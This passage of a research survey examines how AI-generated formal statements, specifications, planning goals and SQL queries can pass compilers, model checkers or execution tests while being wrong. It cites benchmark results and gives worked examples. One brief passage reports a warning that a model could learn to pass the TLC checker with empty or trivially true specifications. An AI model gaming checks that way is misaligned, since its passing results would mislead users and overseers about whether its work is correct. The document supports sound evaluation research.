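|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Variables may be 0 | False |
| Red midpoints | Points may coincide | False |
| Sets M and N | Subtraction stops at 0 | False |
| Triangle inequality | No equality case | True, but weaker |
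| Sums over divisors | n may be 0 | Vacuous |
| Periodic word | 0 counts as a period | Vacuous |

A sound kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement, so the first three mistakes would at least stop a prover, but the failure would not show why. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems whose Lean statements were unprovable and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers solved none of the original versions, and after the corrections one solved only three and the other only two. For most of the 20, then, the provers failed both when the statement was unprovable and when it was just difficult.

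The last three statements would pass every check in this section. Their proofs would be valid, and in the vacuous cases also very short. *The Faithfulness Gap* points out that if a prover succeeds on both a faithful statement and a weakened one, its success doesn't help tell them apart. The mistake can spread if the theorem is added to a library, because other proofs may use it.

However, a surprisingly easy proof is a useful warning that the formal statement may be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 124 that was weaker than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake until the trivial proof appeared. Programs can also look directly for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, as the section on automatic checks of meaning explains.

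### How often compiled statements are wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how far compiling overstates success. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis, and asked eight systems to translate them into Lean without proving them. None of the textbooks contains Lean code, and a theorem can have several correct translations, so the team had no reference answers. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Wrong translations rarely meet this criterion, but some correct ones also fail it.

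The eight systems were two general models, three models trained to translate statements, two models trained to write proofs, and an agent. The agent used GPT-5.2 and could request a draft from a specialised translator, search Mathlib and the web, and compile its attempts to see the error messages. The other seven systems had one attempt without tools. All the figures below are percentages of the statements each system received:

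| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap | Real errors in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.6 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3 | 13.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Herald | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6 | 12.4 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2 | 57.7 | 29.5 | 23.8 |

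The agent compiled 198 statements, and the judges accepted 131. Three human reviewers examined the other 67 without seeing the judges' grades. By majority vote, they found 54 real errors and 13 faithful statements, so at least 23.8 of the agent's 29.5 points come from mistakes in translation. For the other systems, the last column comes from a review by two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose verdicts Zhang and colleagues had first compared with human ones.

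These results no longer reflect the best systems. Models released later in 2026 compile about 95% of the same statements in one attempt without tools, and a review of the rejected ones found few translation errors. The section on measured capability covers the implications of that result.

The size of the gap is a poor guide to which of the eight systems to trust. The agent has the largest gap, but it also produced more than twice as many accepted statements as any other system in the table. Among the statements that compiled, 27% of the agent's were confirmed errors, compared with 68% of Goedel-Prover's, whose gap is half as large. Gemini-2.5-Pro's gap is small partly because few of its statements compiled.

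The two proof-writing models did especially badly, so being good at proving given theorems evidently did not make them good at stating theorems. They often did not follow the instruction to write only a statement, and produced proof steps, malformed code or no statement at all.

Many of the errors by the one-shot systems were crude. Some outputs were tautologies, and some put `True` where a mathematical condition should have been. Others had contradictory assumptions, or gave a single set two algebraic structures with no connection between them. The agent's errors included subtler ones. It could revise a statement until it compiled, and a revision that satisfies the compiler may also change the theorem. (How much compiler feedback contributes is a matter for the section on validators that guide the model.)

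*The Faithfulness Gap* reports a pilot study on graduate-level analysis in which 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning in at least one way. This figure is not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the statements and the method of judging were different.

### Two of the agent's errors

The statement that Zhang and colleagues label A-005 is about logarithms of complex functions. Suppose g is an analytic function on a connected open region Z of the complex plane. A logarithm of g is an analytic function G with g(z) = e^G(z) throughout Z. According to the textbook, g has a logarithm exactly when two conditions hold:

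1. g is never zero on Z.
2. g takes every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without passing through 0.

The second condition is essential. Let Z be the plane without 0, and let g(z) = z. This function is never zero on Z, but it has no logarithm, because the imaginary part of a logarithm would increase by 2π on each trip around 0 and so would not return to its starting value. The theorem correctly excludes this case, since a circle around 0 cannot shrink to a point without crossing 0.

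In the agent's Lean version, the second condition requires only that, for every loop γ in Z starting at a point x, *some* loop at g(x) can shrink to a point. This loop need not be the image of γ. The loop that stays at g(x) always meets this requirement, so the condition is always true. The Lean theorem therefore implies that every analytic function without zeros on such a region has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z.

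The Lean code also lets loops shrink anywhere in the complex plane, including through 0, so every loop can shrink to a point. Using the image of γ would therefore not have been enough to fix the statement. Both judges gave the translation 4 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 5, 4 and 3.

Example A-030 is harder to spot. The textbook asks for a proof that a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses, "i.e., a matrix group", contains the identity matrix. The usual proof takes one line: G contains some matrix A and its inverse A⁻¹, so it also contains their product, the identity.

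The agent translated this almost word for word. The hypotheses in its translation are that if A and B are in G then so is AB, and that if A is in G then so is A⁻¹. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to be the zero matrix, much as it defines 1/0 to be 0. If G contains only the zero matrix, it satisfies every hypothesis, because the zero matrix's square and its Mathlib inverse are both zero. This G does not contain the identity (unless n = 0), so the Lean statement is false. The textbook's phrase "matrix group" implies that every matrix in G has an inverse, and the translation needed this as an explicit hypothesis.

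GPT-5.2 gave this translation 6 out of 10 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave it 10. The human reviewers disagreed more, scoring it 10, 5 and 2. The two who rejected it had noticed how Mathlib defines the inverse.

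## Model checkers and planners: specifications that run but describe the wrong system

Lean checks a theorem without running anything, but specifications of systems and planning problems can be tested more concretely. A model checker explores the system's reachable states, and a *planner* searches for a series of actions that achieves a goal. These tools find mistakes that a parser can't, such as a sequence of signals that lets two trains collide. But they take both the system and the goal from the artefact, so if an AI model has written down the wrong system or goal, they check that instead of the intended one.

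### How a wrong specification passes

Suppose a user asks for a specification of the traffic lights where a north–south road crosses an east–west road. The two lights must never be green together, and each road must keep getting a green light. Here is the main part of a specification in TLA+:

```
VARIABLES ns, ew

Init == ns = "red" /\ ew = "red"

Next == \/ ns = "red" /\ ew = "red" /\ ns' = "green" /\ ew' = ew
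        \/ ns = "red" /\ ew = "red" /\ ew' = "green" /\ ns' = ns
        \/ ns = "green" /\ ns' = "red" /\ ew' = ew
        \/ ew = "green" /\ ew' = "red" /\ ns' = ns

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_<<ns, ew>>

Safe == ~(ns = "green" /\ ew = "green")
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `~` means "not", and `ns'` is the value of `ns` after the next step. Under `Spec`, the lights start as in `Init`, and at each step they either change as `Next` permits or stay as they are.

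SANY, the TLA+ parser, checks the form of the file and would reject a stray semicolon or an undefined name. TLC, the model checker, then reads a configuration file that lists the properties to check, in this case only `Safe`. It starts with both lights red and applies every change that `Next` permits, which gives two new states, each with a different light green. From either state, the green light can only go back to red, so there are three reachable states. `Safe` holds in all three, so the specification passes.

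Yet the specification ignores half of the request, because it lets the north–south light turn green over and over while the east–west traffic waits forever. TLC would report this if the configuration file also listed the property `[]<>(ew = "green")`, which says that the east–west light keeps turning green. Two worse versions would pass as well:

| Version | Reachable states | What TLC accepts |
|---|---|---|
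| As written above | 3 | One road may wait forever |
| `Next` never changes either light | 1 | Both lights stay red |
| Each light changes freely, and `Safe == TRUE` | 4 | Both lights can be green together |

If the lights always stay red, `Safe` holds vacuously because no light is ever green. If `Safe` is defined as `TRUE`, it holds whatever the lights do. *TLA-Prover* (2026) warns that a model that learns to do this will pass TLC on every prompt with specifications that contain no useful information about the system.

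### The 2026 TLA+ study

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* collected 205 specifications from the TLA+ Foundation's public examples. Most went into prompting and tuning sets, which left 26 usable test cases. In each test case, a model had to write the specification from the comments in the original file. The study tested five proprietary models and 25 open-weight ones, including DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models.

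The headline results are that at most 26.6% of the outputs were syntactically correct and 8.6% semantically correct. Both are averages over the 25 open-weight models, and each comes from the prompting strategy that did best on that measure. The 26.6% comes from giving the model three worked examples. The 8.6% comes from also guiding it through the parts of a specification, and with that strategy 24.9% parsed, so the gap was 16.3 points. Individual models varied enormously:

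| Model | Prompting | Parsed (of 26) | Passed TLC (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Examples | 26 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Examples | 24 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Examples | 21 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Examples | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Examples | 20 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | Examples and guidance | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | Examples and guidance | 15 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Examples and guidance | 18 | 0 |

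These results don't show that a small DeepSeek model writes better specifications than GPT-5. The proprietary models were given only the examples. Every open-weight model failed TLC when prompted that way, and the study attributes 97% of those failures to the test set-up. Each model also had only one attempt per test case.

Here, "semantic" means that TLC found no violation of the properties in the configuration file. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) point out in a later benchmark, *TLA+-Bench*, that TLC reads those properties as the model's output defines them, so a pass doesn't prove that the output behaves like the reference. TLC also runs with fixed constants, such as the number of computers in a network, so it can miss an error that occurs only in a larger network.

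### Empty passes and missing names

TLA+-Bench contains 403 specifications with configuration files, but 112 of those files list no properties to check, so a pass with one of them shows only that the specification runs. Of the 146 specifications that describe systems, 46 have a single reachable state. Bisharat and colleagues left those 46 out of their evaluation because any model passes them.

On the other 100, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote specifications that parsed 87% of the time and passed TLC 16% of the time. No open model passed TLC more than 1% of the time. This casts some doubt on the 14 passes by DeepSeek R1 8B, although those were on different test cases.

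The pass rate depends heavily on what counts as a pass. In one fixed set of model outputs, 10.0% passed TLC, but only 1.7% still passed when the team also required that the system actually do something and that the property being checked make a difference. When the team instead told the models which names the configuration file used and had them write new specifications, 18.7% passed.

TLC looks up each property by its exact name. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a barrier, a mechanism that makes each of several processes wait until all have arrived. The configuration file lists the properties `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`, but the description given to the model includes neither name. A model that calls its property `BarrierSafe` will fail even if the rest of the specification is right. Of the 111 tasks in the study, 78 had at least one such hidden name.

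ALIAS also reports the newest results for leading models. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 28% of the time and GPT-5 passed 9%, though stronger models have come out since. The true rates could be higher or lower because TLC accepts empty specifications and rejects correct ones with the wrong names.

To get around both problems, Bisharat and colleagues also compared the behaviour of each output with that of a reference specification written by people. Their program tries to match the variables and constants of the two specifications, whatever their names, and then uses TLC in both directions:

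- Everything the output can do, the reference must permit. This would catch traffic lights that are green together.
- Everything the reference can do, the output must permit. This would catch lights that never leave red.

The program tries at most 60 rearrangements of the names, so it could miss the right match in a large specification. Even so, it removes most of the effect of naming on the pass rate. When the team replaced the original names in the tasks with random ones, Opus 4.8's pass rate fell by 10 points under the usual grading, from 28% to 18%, but by about 3 points when they graded behaviour.

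### Translating English into temporal logic

Engineers often write individual requirements in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("now or at some later time") to ordinary logic. Take the requirement that whenever a car is waiting, the light eventually turns green. Here are three formulas that a parser would accept:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(car → F green) | Whenever a car is waiting, the light eventually turns green |
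| (G car) → F green | If a car is waiting at every moment, the light eventually turns green |
| F(car → F green) | At some moment, either no car is waiting or a green light will follow |

Only the first is right. A light that never turned green would satisfy the other two as long as the road was empty at some point.

In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested seven older language models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 447 English requirements with reference formulas. They used the model checker NuSMV to check whether the language model's formula implied the reference formula and vice versa. If both implications hold, the formulas are equivalent, even if they are written differently. For example, "No more than one thread can have the lock" can become ¬(x₁ ∧ x₂) or a longer list of the permitted cases, and this test accepts either.

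On average, nearly half of the outputs were well formed and 24.4% were equivalent to the reference. Both figures appear to be shares of all outputs, in which case about half of the well-formed formulas were wrong. The most common errors were misplacing an operator, as in the second formula above, and confusing G with F, as in the third.

The reference implied the model's formula in 34.5% of cases, and the model's formula implied the reference in 31.5%. Excluding equivalent formulas, the model's formula required too little in about 10% of all cases and too much in about 7%. By the definitions Danso and colleagues give, the models therefore erred more often by requiring too little, although Danso and colleagues interpret the figures as a tendency to require too much.

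In the syntactic tests, models also had to judge whether a given formula was well formed. Even with the grammar in the prompt, they rejected about half of the valid formulas and accepted 15% of the malformed ones. One model rejected a valid formula because it contained a variable called "wykepokyro". A parser checks well-formedness correctly every time, so there is no reason to use an LLM for it.

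Models did better when the task was to complete a Python program. They built each formula from Python objects, roughly like `Always(Implies(car, Eventually(green)))`, instead of writing it as text, and a program converted the result to LTL. The highest equivalence rate of any model rose from 65.6% with a minimal prompt to 72.1% with Python. Python helped more when models had to decide whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. They recognised 78% of the satisfying sequences, up from 56%. The team suggests that models know Python well and that the objects make it harder to misuse an operator. But a model can still choose `Eventually` where it needs `Always`.

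Comparing formulas fairly is difficult for much the same reason as in TLA+. If the reference uses "car" and the model writes "vehicle_waiting", NuSMV treats them as unrelated. A model may also divide the sentence differently from the reference. Given "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute", some models turned the whole sentence into a single variable, which hides its logical structure. In the main translation test, Danso and colleagues therefore gave the models a list of variables and their meanings, and they recommend that future translation systems accept such a list. They also recommend keeping test data private, because models' training data may include public benchmarks.

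In a small follow-up with such a list, Claude 4.5 translated 56 security requirements. Between 37.5% and 59.4% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference, depending on the prompt.

### Planning problems with the wrong goal

A planning problem in PDDL, the standard language for such problems, consists of two files. The domain file lists the possible actions and their preconditions and effects. The problem file gives the starting state and the goal. In the translation tasks below, people supply the domain file and the model writes the problem file.

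Suppose block c is on block a, and block b is beside them on the table. The user wants a tower with a on top, b in the middle and c at the bottom. A planner starts from the initial state and searches for a sequence of actions, such as picking up a block or stacking it on another, that makes every part of the goal true. Here is what it would find for five goals that a model might write:

| Goal | Shortest plan | Outcome |
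|---|---|---|
| `(on a b) (on b c)` | 6 actions | The tower the user wanted |
| `(on a b)` | 4 actions | Block c is left out of the tower |
| `(on c b) (on b a)` | 6 actions | The tower is upside down |
| `(on c a)` | No actions | The goal is already true |
| `(on a b) (on b a)` | None exists | The planner reports failure |

All five goals parse. The planner rejects only the impossible one and finds valid plans for three goals that the user did not ask for.

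*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. Its benchmark has 145,918 planning problems with English descriptions, about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. As noted earlier, 96.1% of GPT-4o's outputs parsed but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. A planner could solve 94.4% of the outputs, so it rejected few that the parser had accepted. Nearly three quarters of the solvable problems were wrong.

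A text comparison would not have been enough to establish this, because one goal can take many forms. In the example, a model could add `(on-table c)` and `(clear a)` to the correct goal without changing it, since both must be true once the tower is finished. Zuo and colleagues define two problems with the same rules as equivalent if one can match their propositions one to one so that the states, actions, starting state and set of goal states of one problem become those of the other. Their program tests this in three steps:

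1. It turns the starting state and the goal of each problem into graphs that link every fact to the objects it concerns.
2. It adds to each goal all the facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached, such as `(on-table c)`.
3. It joins the start and goal graphs of each problem, and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two joined graphs identical.

If the user only wants "a tower of three blocks", the blocks can be in any order, so the program compares the starting states and the goals separately.

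Zuo and colleagues proved that the test accepts exactly the problems that meet their definition, but object names don't matter under that definition. If all three blocks had started on the table, swapping the names a and c would turn the correct problem into the upside-down one. The test would therefore accept the upside-down problem, even though a user with labelled blocks would not.

The low score for GPT-4o, now an old model, is partly due to technical errors. Models often declared types for objects in domains that don't use types, and accuracy rose considerably when the team ignored this error. The second step of the test needs code written specially for each domain, which makes the test hard to extend beyond the benchmark's three domains.

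### What a bounded test can miss

For some formal languages, a program can always determine whether two specifications are equivalent. One example is the *finite automaton*, a machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a finite set of states, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. To compare two automata, a program can run them side by side and record which pairs of states they reach. If it reaches a pair in which only one automaton accepts, the letters that led there are a counterexample. If it runs out of new pairs first, the automata agree on every string. Automata with *m* and *n* states have at most *m* × *n* pairs, so the search always ends.

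In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) used a weaker test. They asked GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write automata as JSON records. A program checked the JSON and made sure that each state had exactly one move for every letter. It then compared the automaton with the reference on all strings of up to 6 letters and on 2,000 random strings of 7 to 15 letters. Two people also inspected every automaton.

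This caught many errors. In one task, the automaton had to accept strings of a's and b's in which the fourth letter from the end is a, and "bb" never comes before an a. Gemini's automaton accepted "aaa", which has only three letters.

Suppose the task is to accept every string except the one made of exactly ten a's, and a model writes an automaton that accepts everything. The two differ on only that string. There are 65,408 strings of 7 to 15 letters, so if the test picks among them evenly, it has about a 3% chance of finding the difference. If the excluded string were 16 a's, the test could never find it, because it only tries strings of up to 15 letters. The exact method would find the error in the ten-letter case after checking at most 12 pairs of states.

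Shelat and colleagues found that the models got 84% to 90% of problems from textbooks and websites right, but only 21% to 59% of new ones with the same style of prompt. They attribute the drop to memorisation, but many of the new problems were also more complicated. They also acknowledge that their test may overstate accuracy by missing errors.

For richer languages there may be no method that settles every case, and researchers have to accept a bound. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas*, asked two models for 20 different formulas for each of 11 simple properties. Alloy is a specification language whose analyser looks for counterexamples up to a chosen size, by default three objects of each kind. Adding up the results for the 220 formulas from each model gives:

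| Model | Correct | Valid but wrong | Syntax error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 107 | 56 | 57 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 158 | 27 | 35 |

One of the properties was that a network of links contains no loops. A formula that ruled out only loops of one, two or three links would pass the analyser at its default setting, because any loop among three objects is that short. A loop of four would reveal the mistake. Raising the limit to four would catch this formula, but not one that ruled out loops of up to four links. (Later sections cover equivalence proofs for SQL queries and Lean statements.)

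### How general the pattern is

Five of the 34 studies that Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed report that AI models handled syntax better than meaning. The five include studies of UML and SysML, two languages for diagramming software and other systems. In another study, GPT-3.5 turned short descriptions of what users wanted into diagrams without syntax errors, but added elements that the descriptions didn't mention.

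The review classes 16 of the studies as strong or promising and only five as relatively weak. But four studies mostly tested whether the output parsed or compiled and did little to check its meaning. One of these four, the only study in the review that used GPT-5, is among the 16 classed as strong or promising.

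## Comparing results with a reference answer: database queries

SQL queries are easy to run, so researchers who test models on them can compare results instead of comparing the queries themselves. They give the model a question and a description of a database, then run the model's query and a reference query on that database. *Execution accuracy* is the share of questions for which the two results match. For a model's query *P*, a reference query *Q* and a test database *D*:

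score = 1 if P(D) = Q(D), and 0 otherwise

As with planning goals, comparing the text of a query with the text of the reference answer would be too strict. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) gives the example of a query that lists the same conditions in a different order.

Two benchmarks matter most in this section. The first is BIRD, whose website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists 12,751 questions with reference queries on 95 databases. Many questions include a note explaining a term or code in the data. Researchers mostly use its development set of 1,534 questions (Dev) or a selection of 500 (Mini-Dev). The second is XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, which draws on business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. Its Snow version has 547 questions.

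BIRD compares results as sets of rows, so row order and repeated rows don't affect the score, and a query that lists the right customers in the wrong order still passes.

*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that companies have no reference queries for the questions their users ask. A company can therefore use execution accuracy to help choose a system, but not to check the system's daily output.

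### Different queries with the same result

Suppose the company that sells lamps and chairs keeps this table of orders:

| Order | Customer | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adams | desk lamp |
| 2 | Baker | desk lamp |
| 3 | Baker | chair |

A manager asks how many customers have ordered desk lamps. The reference query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders
WHERE product = 'desk lamp'
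```

`DISTINCT` makes the query count each customer once. One model leaves the word out, so its query counts orders. Another model keeps it but counts customers who ordered any product ending in "lamp". Here is what the three queries return as the table grows:

| Query | Orders 1–3 | After order 4 (Adams, desk lamp) | After order 5 (Clark, floor lamp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 2 | 2 |
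| Without `DISTINCT` | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Any product ending in "lamp" | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Both wrong queries pass on the original table. Order 4 exposes the first mistake, but exposing the second requires a customer who bought only some other kind of lamp.

*The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a query that passed without a required `DISTINCT` because the test database contained no duplicates. Adding rows exposes a mistake only if they make the faulty query return a different result from the correct one. In *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026), a test added rows to expose nine deliberately broken queries, and the results of eight changed.

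### Correct queries that fail

Suppose the person who wrote the reference query forgot `DISTINCT`. When Adams has two orders, the reference returns 3, and a model's query that correctly returns 2 fails the check.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from the BIRD benchmark whose reference query is wrong. The question is what percentage of trading cards without a "power" value are in French. The reference query joins the cards to a table that has one row per translation, then divides the number of French rows by the total number of rows. A card with translations into eight languages therefore counts eight times in the denominator, and the query returns 13.0%. Counting each card once gives 14,892 of 31,053, or 48.0%, but a model that returned this correct answer would score zero on this question.

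A correct query can also fail because the question doesn't specify the form of the answer. Another BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The reference returns the driver's ID number, so a query that returns the driver's name fails. For seven of the Spider 2.0 questions that Jin and colleagues examined, a query passes only if it deletes quotation marks from the results, even though the questions don't call for this.

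Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, compared execution accuracy with expert opinion on 585 queries. They kept only queries on which two experts had independently reached the same verdict. Execution accuracy agreed with the experts 55.9% of the time. The accuracy, F1 and correlation figures that they report together imply these counts:

| Expert verdict | Passed by execution accuracy | Failed by execution accuracy |
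|---|---|---|
| Correct | 171 | 255 |
| Wrong | 3 | 156 |

Nearly all the disagreements are false rejections. Only 30% of the sample's queries passed, while the systems that supplied its BIRD queries pass between 51% and 72% of the questions in Mini-Dev, so the sample seems to contain unusually many failures. Execution accuracy rejects 60% of the correct queries in the sample, but the rate is probably lower on the whole benchmark.

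### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, set out to measure how often queries pass by luck. Their program, SpotIt, takes a model's query that has passed on BIRD's own database and searches for another database on which it differs from the reference:

1. It sets up tables with one row each and leaves the values unknown.
2. It writes logical formulas for what each query would return, and adds the condition that the two results differ.
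3. A solver looks for values that satisfy all the formulas. If it finds some, SpotIt runs both queries on the resulting database to confirm the difference.
4. If there are no such values, SpotIt allows another row in each table and tries again, up to five rows.

For example, if one query selects IDs greater than 1 and the other selects IDs greater than 2, the solver needs only one row, with the ID 2, to show that they differ.

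The search needs a limit because no program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent. The limit of five rows seems to miss few differences, since raising it above three exposed few more in a trial with one system. A newer checker in *Bound to be Complete* (2026) can establish that two queries are equivalent when it finds no database on which their results differ, though it too must be limited to part of SQL. If SpotIt ran out of time or could not handle a query, the query still counted as a pass. This happened fairly rarely, as SpotIt could encode 94% to 97% of the query pairs from each system.

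These three differences went unnoticed on BIRD's database:

| Question | Difference | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| When was the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein born? | The reference should exclude two codes for normal results, but a slip in its condition means that it excludes only one | Faulty reference |
| Which college does the person called Katy with a given major attend? | The model's query finds anyone called Katy | Model's error |
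| How many male patients tested in 1995–1997 and diagnosed with Behçet's disease were not admitted to hospital? | One query counts examinations and the other counts patients | Ambiguous question |

For the first question, SpotIt produced a database with a single patient, whose result has the code that the reference fails to exclude. The reference returns this patient's date of birth, and the model's query correctly returns nothing. The date, 1 January 1000, is impossible, which doesn't matter here, but some queries might differ only on impossible data. According to *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026), a later version of SpotIt lets users specify what realistic data look like.

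Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten leading systems on BIRD Dev. Scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. They fell by 10.2 to 14.3 points when the team also tried each database that had exposed one system's query on the queries of the other systems. The table gives the results of that stricter test for five of the ten:

| System | Execution accuracy | Rank | With SpotIt | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
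| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.3% | 1 | 57.8% | 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 2 | 59.1% | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 3 | 55.0% | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 4 | 59.0% | 2 |
| CHESS | 63.6% | 9 | 52.4% | 9 |

SpotIt's lower scores are not better estimates of how many questions the systems answered correctly, because SpotIt checks each query against the reference, not against the question. A correct query that passes on BIRD's database will fail under SpotIt if the reference is wrong in a way that BIRD's database doesn't reveal.

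The team examined a random sample of 50 differences from CSC-SQL, the system with the highest execution accuracy. The reference was wrong in 64% of them, the model was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. CSC-SQL lost 207 passes, so if the sample is representative, about 54 of them were the model's errors. Counting only those would lower its score by about 3.5 points instead of 13.5, although this estimate is very rough because it is based on 13 errors in a sample of 50.

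References looked even worse where all ten systems disagreed with them. On 36 questions, every system's query passed on BIRD's database but gave a different result from the reference on another database. The reference was wrong in 31 cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

### Auditing the reference answers

Jin and colleagues checked the references directly. They audited 498 questions in the first version of BIRD Mini-Dev and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries were public. The audit had three stages:

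1. An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 model examined each question, its note and its reference query. It ran up to 30 steps of its own queries against the database and wrote a report on any faults.
2. Two of the researchers independently reviewed every question that the agent had flagged, running further queries and looking up facts where necessary. All four researchers discussed the cases on which the two disagreed.
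3. The researchers looked for similar faults in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included faults that SQL experts at the company Arcwise had found earlier.

People with SQL expertise thus made all the final decisions. The reviewers confirmed 228 of the 274 BIRD questions that the agent flagged, and the third stage brought the total to 263 (52.8%). In Spider 2.0-Snow, they confirmed 70 of 79 flagged questions, and the final total was 76 (62.8%).

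They sorted the faults into four types. A question can have more than one:

| Type of fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't follow the question | 77 | 37 | The question asks for values strictly between two limits, but the query includes the limits |
| The query misreads the data or the structure of the database | 152 | 44 | The query counts a card once per translation |
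| The query or note relies on wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 | A Formula 1 driver who ended a lap behind the leader is treated as not having finished |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables |

An error of the first type in Spider 2.0 concerns the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The database function that creates a point takes the longitude first, but the reference query gives the latitude first, so it searches around latitude 51.5 and longitude 26.75, in north-western Ukraine. The query still runs because both numbers are valid in either position.

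A BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The note given to the model with the question defines this as "K-12", and the reference query sorts the schools by K-12 enrolment. But the K stands for kindergarten, so the figures include children below grade 1. A model that follows the note will pass, while one that tries to leave out the kindergarten pupils may fail.

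The error rates depend a good deal on what counts as an error. Arcwise's experts had found faults in 32.3% of the same BIRD questions. Pei and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6.91% of the reference queries in BIRD Dev are wrong, but in their own audit about 25% of the sampled items drew an objection from at least one annotator. Jin and colleagues count ambiguous questions and faulty notes as well as wrong queries, which partly explains their higher figure. The agent's reports may also have made reviewers more likely to find fault. But the reviewers did not systematically check the questions that the agent had passed, so they may have missed some errors.

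### What corrections do to the rankings

A fault in a reference does not always change scores, because a wrong reference can still return the right result. To measure how such faults affect scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD Dev and corrected the 48 that had faults. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions, 17 notes and one database description.

For six questions they also added rows to the database so that wrong queries could no longer pass. One was the question about the slowest third lap. The reference query sorted lap times as text, which puts "11:00.365" before "2:00.000" because 1 comes before 2. No lap in the original data was slow enough to reveal the mistake, so the team added an 11-minute lap.

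They then ran 16 publicly available systems on the original and corrected versions. Twelve improved and four got worse, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. The table shows seven of the 16:

| System | Original score | Rank | Corrected score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 | 1 | 71 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 | 2 | 69 | 11 |
| GSR | 66 | 4 | 68 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 64 | 6 | 81 | 1 (tied) |
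| CHESS | 62 | 7 | 81 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 | 14 | 75 | 5 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 | 15 | 52 | 16 |

The average score rose from 62.4 to 70.5. Most of the rise seems to come from correcting the reference queries rather than from clearer questions, which could have made the task easier. When the team corrected only the reference queries by hand and left the questions and notes alone, the average was 70.4. The added rows lowered the average by about 1.3 points. Like the rough estimate from SpotIt, these results suggest that wrong references lower execution accuracy on BIRD more than lucky matches raise it.

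CHESS benefited most because it had often been right when the reference was wrong. On 12 questions, it went from failing to passing when the team corrected only the reference query. In five of the 12, the human annotators had forgotten `DISTINCT` inside a count. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake on two of these five, so it lost credit when the team corrected the references. The corrections also explain how CHESS could tie for first place here but come ninth of ten with SpotIt, which used the uncorrected references.

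The rankings are much less certain than the general rise in scores. Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, on a scale from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The 16 systems' rankings on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with their rankings on the full BIRD Dev set, so the sample represented the leaderboard fairly well. The correlation between their rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions was only 0.32, but with 16 systems that value is compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one (p = 0.23).

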